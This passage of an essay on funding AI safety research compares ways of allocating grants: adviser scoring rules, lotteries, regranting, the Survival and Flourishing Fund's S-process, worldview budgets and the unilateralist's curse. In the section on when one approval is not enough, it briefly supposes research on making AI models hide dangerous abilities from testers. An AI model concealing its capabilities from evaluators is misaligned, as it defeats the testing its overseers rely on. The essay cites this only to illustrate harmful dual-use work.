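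Evidence is worth paying for only if it could change a grant. Suppose oversight, interpretability and agent theory again have existing funding of 30, 3 and 1, with logarithmic returns. The weaker test would leave the foundation's credence in oversight at 55% or 45%, but it would fund oversight only above 68%. The test also doesn't distinguish interpretability from agent theory. The foundation would therefore give the three agendas 0, 5.4 and 4.6 whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to it. A trustee can check for this by writing down, before paying for a test, the grants she would make after each result.

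Spreading money can itself produce evidence. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models someone who divides a fixed effort between approaches and can't tell whether a failure means that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. If the foundation funds only oversight and sees no progress for two years, it can't tell either. If it has also made small grants to the other agendas and they have progressed, it has some reason to think the approach is at fault. This is a good argument for modest early grants to several agendas, provided that each is large enough to produce a result and someone compares the results later.

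### Slow agendas and short timelines

A research agenda can be right and still produce results too late. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines slightly again. These dates are for automated programming, and systems that could take over might come later. The summit attendees' median for AGI was 2033, while the expert panel's was around 2050.

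Suppose agent theory needs ten years to deliver, and the foundation's 20% was its credence that the theory will matter if there is enough time. The foundation should then multiply the 20% by the chance that there will be enough time, unless the 20% already allowed for the theory arriving too late. The table shows how this changes the grant for agent theory if returns are logarithmic and the other two agendas deliver in time.

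| Chance that there is time | Credence in agent theory | Grant if nobody else is paying | Grant if others give 30, 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 75% | 15% | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 35% | 7% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 3% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Someone who accepts the expert panel's median might reasonably use a figure near 75%. Someone who agrees with the summit attendees might use one near 35%, and someone with still shorter timelines might use 15%. At 35%, agent theory should still get $1.6 million in the crowded case because so few other people fund it. At 15%, it would get about $300,000, which may be too little to support a team. Because projects have a minimum workable size, short timelines can mean giving a slow agenda no funding at all.

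Short timelines also make waiting for evidence more harmful. The stronger of the two tests raised the expected good by about 10%. If it took a year, and the delay made all the foundation's grants achieve 10% less, the foundation would do slightly better to spread its money now. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that delay does a lot of harm, because new researchers need time to train and organisations need years to earn trust. This argument is strongest for work that takes a long time to build up, and weaker for an experiment that any competent team could run next year. The foundation can often fund the urgent work while it waits for the test result.

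But the ten-year figure for agent theory may be out of date. It is based on people doing the mathematics, and AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 was much faster than almost anyone had forecast. If AI systems can prove in weeks what would have taken theorists years, the slow part may be deciding which definitions and theorems would make anyone safer. So before the foundation cuts its grant, it should ask the theorists which parts of their ten-year plan they could hand to an AI system today, and how long the rest would take.

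## How funders can allocate money when their advisers disagree

The foundation with $10 million now knows roughly how widely to spread its money, but it still has to choose between particular proposals, and its advisers disagree about those too. Suppose three advisers score two proposals from 0 to 10, and the foundation can fund only one. A proposal for research in agent theory gets a 9 from one adviser and a 2 from each of the others. A proposal to build better monitors for AI agents gets a 5 from all three. The proposal that gets funded depends on how the foundation combines the scores, so its choice of procedure also determines how much influence a minority opinion can have.

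### Five procedures

If the foundation averages the scores, monitoring wins with 5 to agent theory's 4.3. A 10 from the enthusiast would have raised agent theory's average only to 4.7. A proposal with one strong supporter therefore still needs tolerable scores from everyone else, so applicants have a reason to leave out anything that might put a reviewer off.

Averaging makes sense if the advisers are equally reliable and a 10 stands for twice as much good as a 5. But advisers may use each extra point to mean a doubling of the expected good, so that a 9 is worth 512 units, a 5 is worth 32 and a 2 is worth 4. Agent theory then averages 173 units against 32 for monitoring, even though the advisers' opinions are the same. Wu and Dworkin (2023) note in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* that common ways of evaluating proposals leave implicit how much the funder values each possible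 result (her utility function). A foundation can avoid much of this problem by asking advisers how much good a grant would do compared with a familiar grant, and averaging those answers.

Under a champion rule, one sufficiently enthusiastic adviser is enough to get a proposal funded, so agent theory wins by 9 to 5. This works well when the enthusiast knows something the others don't, or when the best grants are so much better than ordinary ones that missing one is a bigger loss than funding several failures. But it also lets one adviser's mistake get a poor proposal funded. If each adviser independently makes this mistake with 5% of poor proposals, a poor proposal has a 14% chance of finding a champion among three advisers and a 46% chance among twelve. A foundation with a large panel should therefore limit how many proposals each adviser can champion, perhaps to one per round.

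The foundation could instead give each adviser a third of the money. If both projects can use part of what they asked for, agent theory gets one third and monitoring gets two thirds. Nobody can outvote the enthusiast, but advisers who spend separately can miss grants that they would all like. Suppose Rosa and Henrik each control $1 million. Each values a million spent on their own favourite project at 9 units, on the other's favourite at 0, and on independent testing of models at 6. If both back their favourites, each counts 9 units of value. If both fund testing, each counts 12. Yet whatever Henrik does, Rosa counts 3 more units if she backs her favourite, and the same goes for him. To do better, they have to agree to fund testing and trust each other to do it.

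Regranting gives individuals money to distribute without asking anyone else, so the enthusiast could fund agent theory the same week. On Manifund, an online platform, regrantors can make decisions within days. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, while Coefficient Giving made 226, averaging about $1.8 million. Regranting is most useful for small, odd or urgent projects. It helps a minority view only if the funder chooses regrantors who hold that view.

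In a lottery, the foundation sets a minimum standard and draws at random among the proposals that meet it. If the standard is an average score of 4, both proposals have an even chance, but if it is 5, the agent theory proposal is excluded from the draw.

| Procedure | Agent theory (9, 2, 2) | Monitoring (5, 5, 5) | What a minority view needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores | Loses | Wins | No very low scores |
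| Champion rule | Wins | Loses | One enthusiast |
| Separate budgets | One third of the money | Two thirds | An adviser with a budget |
| Regranting | Whatever the enthusiast gives | Whatever the others give | A regrantor who shares it |
| Lottery above an average of 4 | Even chance | Even chance | A pass mark it can reach |

### How much scores mean

Science funders have more experience with these procedures than AI safety funders do. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, using the agency's own method. On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. But all 25 had eventually won funding, so the sample excluded the very weak proposals that reviewers would be more likely to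 agree about.

In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) used scores for 2,705 proposals to Australia's main funder of medical research, including the weak ones. They recalculated the results many times, drawing the panel members' scores at random each time. In these simulations, 9% of proposals always won funding, 61% never did, and the other 29% won or lost depending on which scores were drawn. Reviewers can apparently recognise many of the worst proposals and some of the best, but they have trouble ranking those in between.

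Small differences between averages therefore mean little. If each adviser's score typically misses a proposal's true quality by two points, and the advisers' errors are unrelated, the monitoring proposal has only about a two-in-three chance of being better than the agent theory proposal. With a gap that small, the foundation would need nearly 50 advisers to be 95% sure that the monitoring proposal was better.

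But random error of that size would rarely put two advisers seven points apart. If one adviser gives a 9 and two others give a 2, they probably disagree about something specific, such as whether theoretical work can produce useful results before very capable AI arrives. The foundation should find out what the disagreement is before it draws lots.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed applicants. Of those who replied, 63% supported the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it, and support was higher among people who had won. Most said the lottery had made no difference to how long they spent on their applications, so it doesn't seem to have saved them much work. The survey covered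 applicants' opinions of the lottery, so it can't show whether the lottery picked better research.

Denmark's Villum Foundation has tried a champion rule in the Villum Experiment, a programme for unusual ideas. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and each reviewer can pick one proposal for funding whatever the others think. The programme shows that a foundation can use such a rule without letting one reviewer control the funding decisions. To learn whether champions choose better projects, a foundation would have to follow their picks for years and compare them with the panel's ordinary choices.

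### The S-process

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds AI safety through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund's method, called the S-process (short for "simulation process"), combines a champion rule with separate budgets. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that 12 advisers, known as recommenders, took part and that the fund recommended $34.33 million in grants. About 86% of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

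The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisations apply. People chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser can give applicants an early "speculation grant", which guarantees them a place in the main round.
2. For each application, every recommender submits a marginal utility function, a curve that gives the value of each further dollar. She might put a high value on a group's first $100,000 and no value on anything beyond it.
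3. The recommenders meet, discuss their differences and revise their curves. In the version that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described, they chose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as she likes.
4. Tallinn submits curves too, one for each recommender, which give the value to him of letting that person direct each further dollar.
5. A program lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, a recommender gives $1,000 to whichever application she now values most, allowing for what it has already received. This goes on until the recommenders have used up their budgets, and Tallinn can then adjust the results.

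Tallinn's curves determine how much weight each recommender gets. Suppose he values the first dollar one recommender directs twice as much as the first dollar another directs, and for both, the value of each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at $200,000. If he has $150,000 to distribute and always assigns the next dollar to the recommender for whom he values it most, one will direct about $117,000 and the other about $33,000.

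The S-process would help the agent-theory proposal most if it had many rivals. Suppose it has nine, all three advisers scored each rival 5, and each adviser has $100,000 to allocate. Suppose also that a score is the value of a proposal's first dollar, and that the value of further dollars falls steadily to zero at $300,000. The enthusiast gives all her money to agent theory, because the next dollar there would still be worth 6 to her when her money runs out, more than the 5 she assigns to a rival's first dollar. The other two advisers spread their $200,000 over the nine rivals, giving each about $22,000. If the foundation averaged the three advisers' valuations instead, agent theory would get nothing, because its first dollar would be worth 4.3, while the next dollar to each rival would still be worth 4.4 after the rivals had shared the whole $300,000.

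SFF does include some averaging. An artificial thirteenth recommender uses the average of everyone's curves, and in 2025 it directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. Its allocations were quite different from those of the individual recommenders. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the averaged recommender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nothing from it. Of the $1.607 million SFF recommended for the institute, $1.561 million came from three recommenders who had instructions to pay special attention to human freedom. Most of that depended on the institute raising matching donations.

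This looks like a champion rule at work, but the institute's low total from the main track may also partly reflect who the recommenders were. Two of the six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, work at the institute, and the rules of an earlier round barred recommenders from funding an organisation if they had a conflict of interest.

The funder's weights also made a large difference. Recommenders on the freedom track directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million on the main track and $0.6 million on a third track, for fairness. SFF had expected to distribute between $2 million and $4 million through each of the freedom and fairness tracks. Under the S-process, a minority of recommenders can't be outvoted, but it can direct only as much money as the funder entrusts to it.

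Projects also need a champion who has time to notice them. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) writes that he had well over 100 applications to evaluate and read most of them once. He was most confident when someone he trusted was on a project or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive achievement. He admits that this favours insiders and that he couldn't fully correct for it.

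Speculation grants add another hurdle. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one, so an unusual project generally needs a supporter before the recommenders see it. The people who make these grants get more money to give away if the recommenders later approve of their choices. That should discourage careless grants, but it also gives them a reason to fund what they think the recommenders will like.

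Asking for curves instead of single scores has practical advantages. Mowshowitz says the older software made it hard to give a group its first $100,000 without also putting a value on much larger sums, which rewarded applicants for asking for too much. Recommenders can now draw the curve more freely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can also rerun the software with a bigger budget. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports simulations with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. METR would have received another $220,000 in the smaller simulation and another $1.21 million in the larger one. Other donors can use these figures to see where the recommenders thought more money would help.

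### Separate budgets for worldviews

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, faced a much wider disagreement in 2016. Campaigns to free hens from cages looked about 10,000 times as good per dollar as the best global health charities if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a human's, but they did no good if chickens don't suffer in a way that matters. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why the organisation put substantial money behind several worldviews, meaning sets of highly debatable beliefs that each favour a certain kind of giving.

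One of Karnofsky's arguments for splitting a budget across worldviews depends on diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one is five times as good a bet as each of the others, and spending ten times as much on a worldview achieves only twice as much. If a tenth of the budget does one unit of good in any of the other nine, it does five in the best one, and the whole budget does ten in the best one. Giving each worldview a tenth does 5 + 9 = 14 units. He adds that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

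He also imagines people with different values who must agree how to use money before they know which of them will have it. They might agree that whoever ends up with far more than the others should put some of it into everyone's favourite causes. At the returns he assumes, the rich person would lose about half of what she could otherwise achieve by her own standards, while the others would gain far more by theirs.

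Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The organisation generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and says it has no precise formula. It accepts that this approach will not do the most good by any single standard. In an earlier update, Open Philanthropy said that each "bucket" of money would have its own standards for judging grants.

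In 2026 Coefficient Giving is funding two of these worldviews on a similar scale. It expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety. It also raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommended global health charities from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

However, all the alignment agendas fall under global catastrophic risk, so separate budgets for worldviews can't stop interpretability from crowding out agent theory, though they can stop malaria nets from crowding out AI safety. Coefficient Giving's main argument for separate budgets also applies less well within alignment. It thinks there may be no common scale for comparing an animal's suffering with a human life. Supporters of oversight and agent theory, however, mostly want the same outcome and disagree about how to achieve it, so a foundation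 can compare their agendas on one scale. If it gives each agenda a budget, its reason should be diminishing returns, or doubt about whether its advisers can compare them fairly.

### Who holds the money

An unpopular proposal has a better chance if there are many independent funders to try. The *AI safety funder bulletin* suggests there are few large ones. It estimates that Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025, and expects that share to fall to about 56% in 2026, mainly because Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation are expanding. The three account for about 90% of the total expected in 2026. SFF and Lightcone Commons, a new fund that also uses the S-process, account for about 3%.

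Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The 2025 figure was about a third of what it gave to all causes, which Berger put at more than $1 billion in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

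Opinion may be even more concentrated than money. Coefficient Giving staff also advise dozens of other AI safety funders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. If five funders reject an applicant, all five may be relying on the same person's opinion.

Governments also fund alignment research, but they tend to choose projects differently. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offered grants of up to £1 million and published a research agenda for applicants to work on. A public body has to justify its choices to people outside the field, which is easier with a published agenda than with one adviser's enthusiasm. But supporters of a minority view then have to persuade officials while the agenda is still being written, because a good proposal that doesn't fit it may never reach the reviewers.

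### When one yes is not enough

Champion rules and regranting let one person approve a grant that everyone else opposes, which can be dangerous if the grant might do harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider groups in which any member can act alone and the result affects everyone. Even if all the members mean well, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act, so the group acts too often. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

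If ten funders judge independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, there is a 65% chance that at least one funds it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten follow one adviser with the same error rate, the chance is only 10%. Funders who share an adviser are therefore less likely to fund a harmful project, but they depend more heavily on that adviser's judgment.

Suppose a team wants to publish a method for making models hide dangerous abilities from testers. The work might help evaluators prepare, or help people who want to fool them. Assume that half of all such projects are harmful, and that each funder approves 10% of the harmful ones and 60% of the good ones. A funder who approves the project can be 86% confident it is good. If she then learns that two others independently refused it, she should be only 54% confident, and after a third independent refusal, only 35%.

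Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, enough to remove the group's bias towards acting. They could discuss the decision, vote, or each take into account that her own approval matters only if the others refuse. A funder should defer to the others' refusal if the project could do serious harm that would be hard to undo, they refused because of that harm, and they formed their opinions more or less independently. If she knows something they didn't, she should tell them and ask again before funding the project.

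She shouldn't give every other funder a veto, though, because that creates the opposite problem. If each of ten funders independently has a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good project, they will block about 65% of good projects. Requiring a majority avoids both problems.

SFF lets recommenders publicly disown a recommendation. In 2025, at least two did this to a grant for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, and SFF still recommended $667,000 for it. Whether SFF was right depends on why they objected. A champion rule is meant to override objections that a grant is poor value, but if they thought this one was dangerous, SFF should have had a good answer before going ahead.

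Most unpopular alignment research isn't dangerous. If the agent-theory project fails, the foundation loses some money and a few theorists lose some time. The other funders may have refused it only because they preferred other projects, so their refusals aren't good evidence that it would be harmful. Suppose the project is good, and each of ten funders has an independent 10% chance of recognising that. If any of them can fund it alone, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If six of the ten had to agree, the chance would fall to about one in 7,000.

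The foundation should therefore ask its advisers whether a proposal could make things worse, and how, before asking them to score it. If an adviser describes a serious danger, the foundation should talk to other funders and go ahead only if most of those who have examined the project would approve it. For other proposals, it could set aside perhaps $2 million of its $10 million for grants that need only one adviser's support, and divide that $2 million equally among the advisers. The enthusiast could then fund agent theory without persuading the other two.
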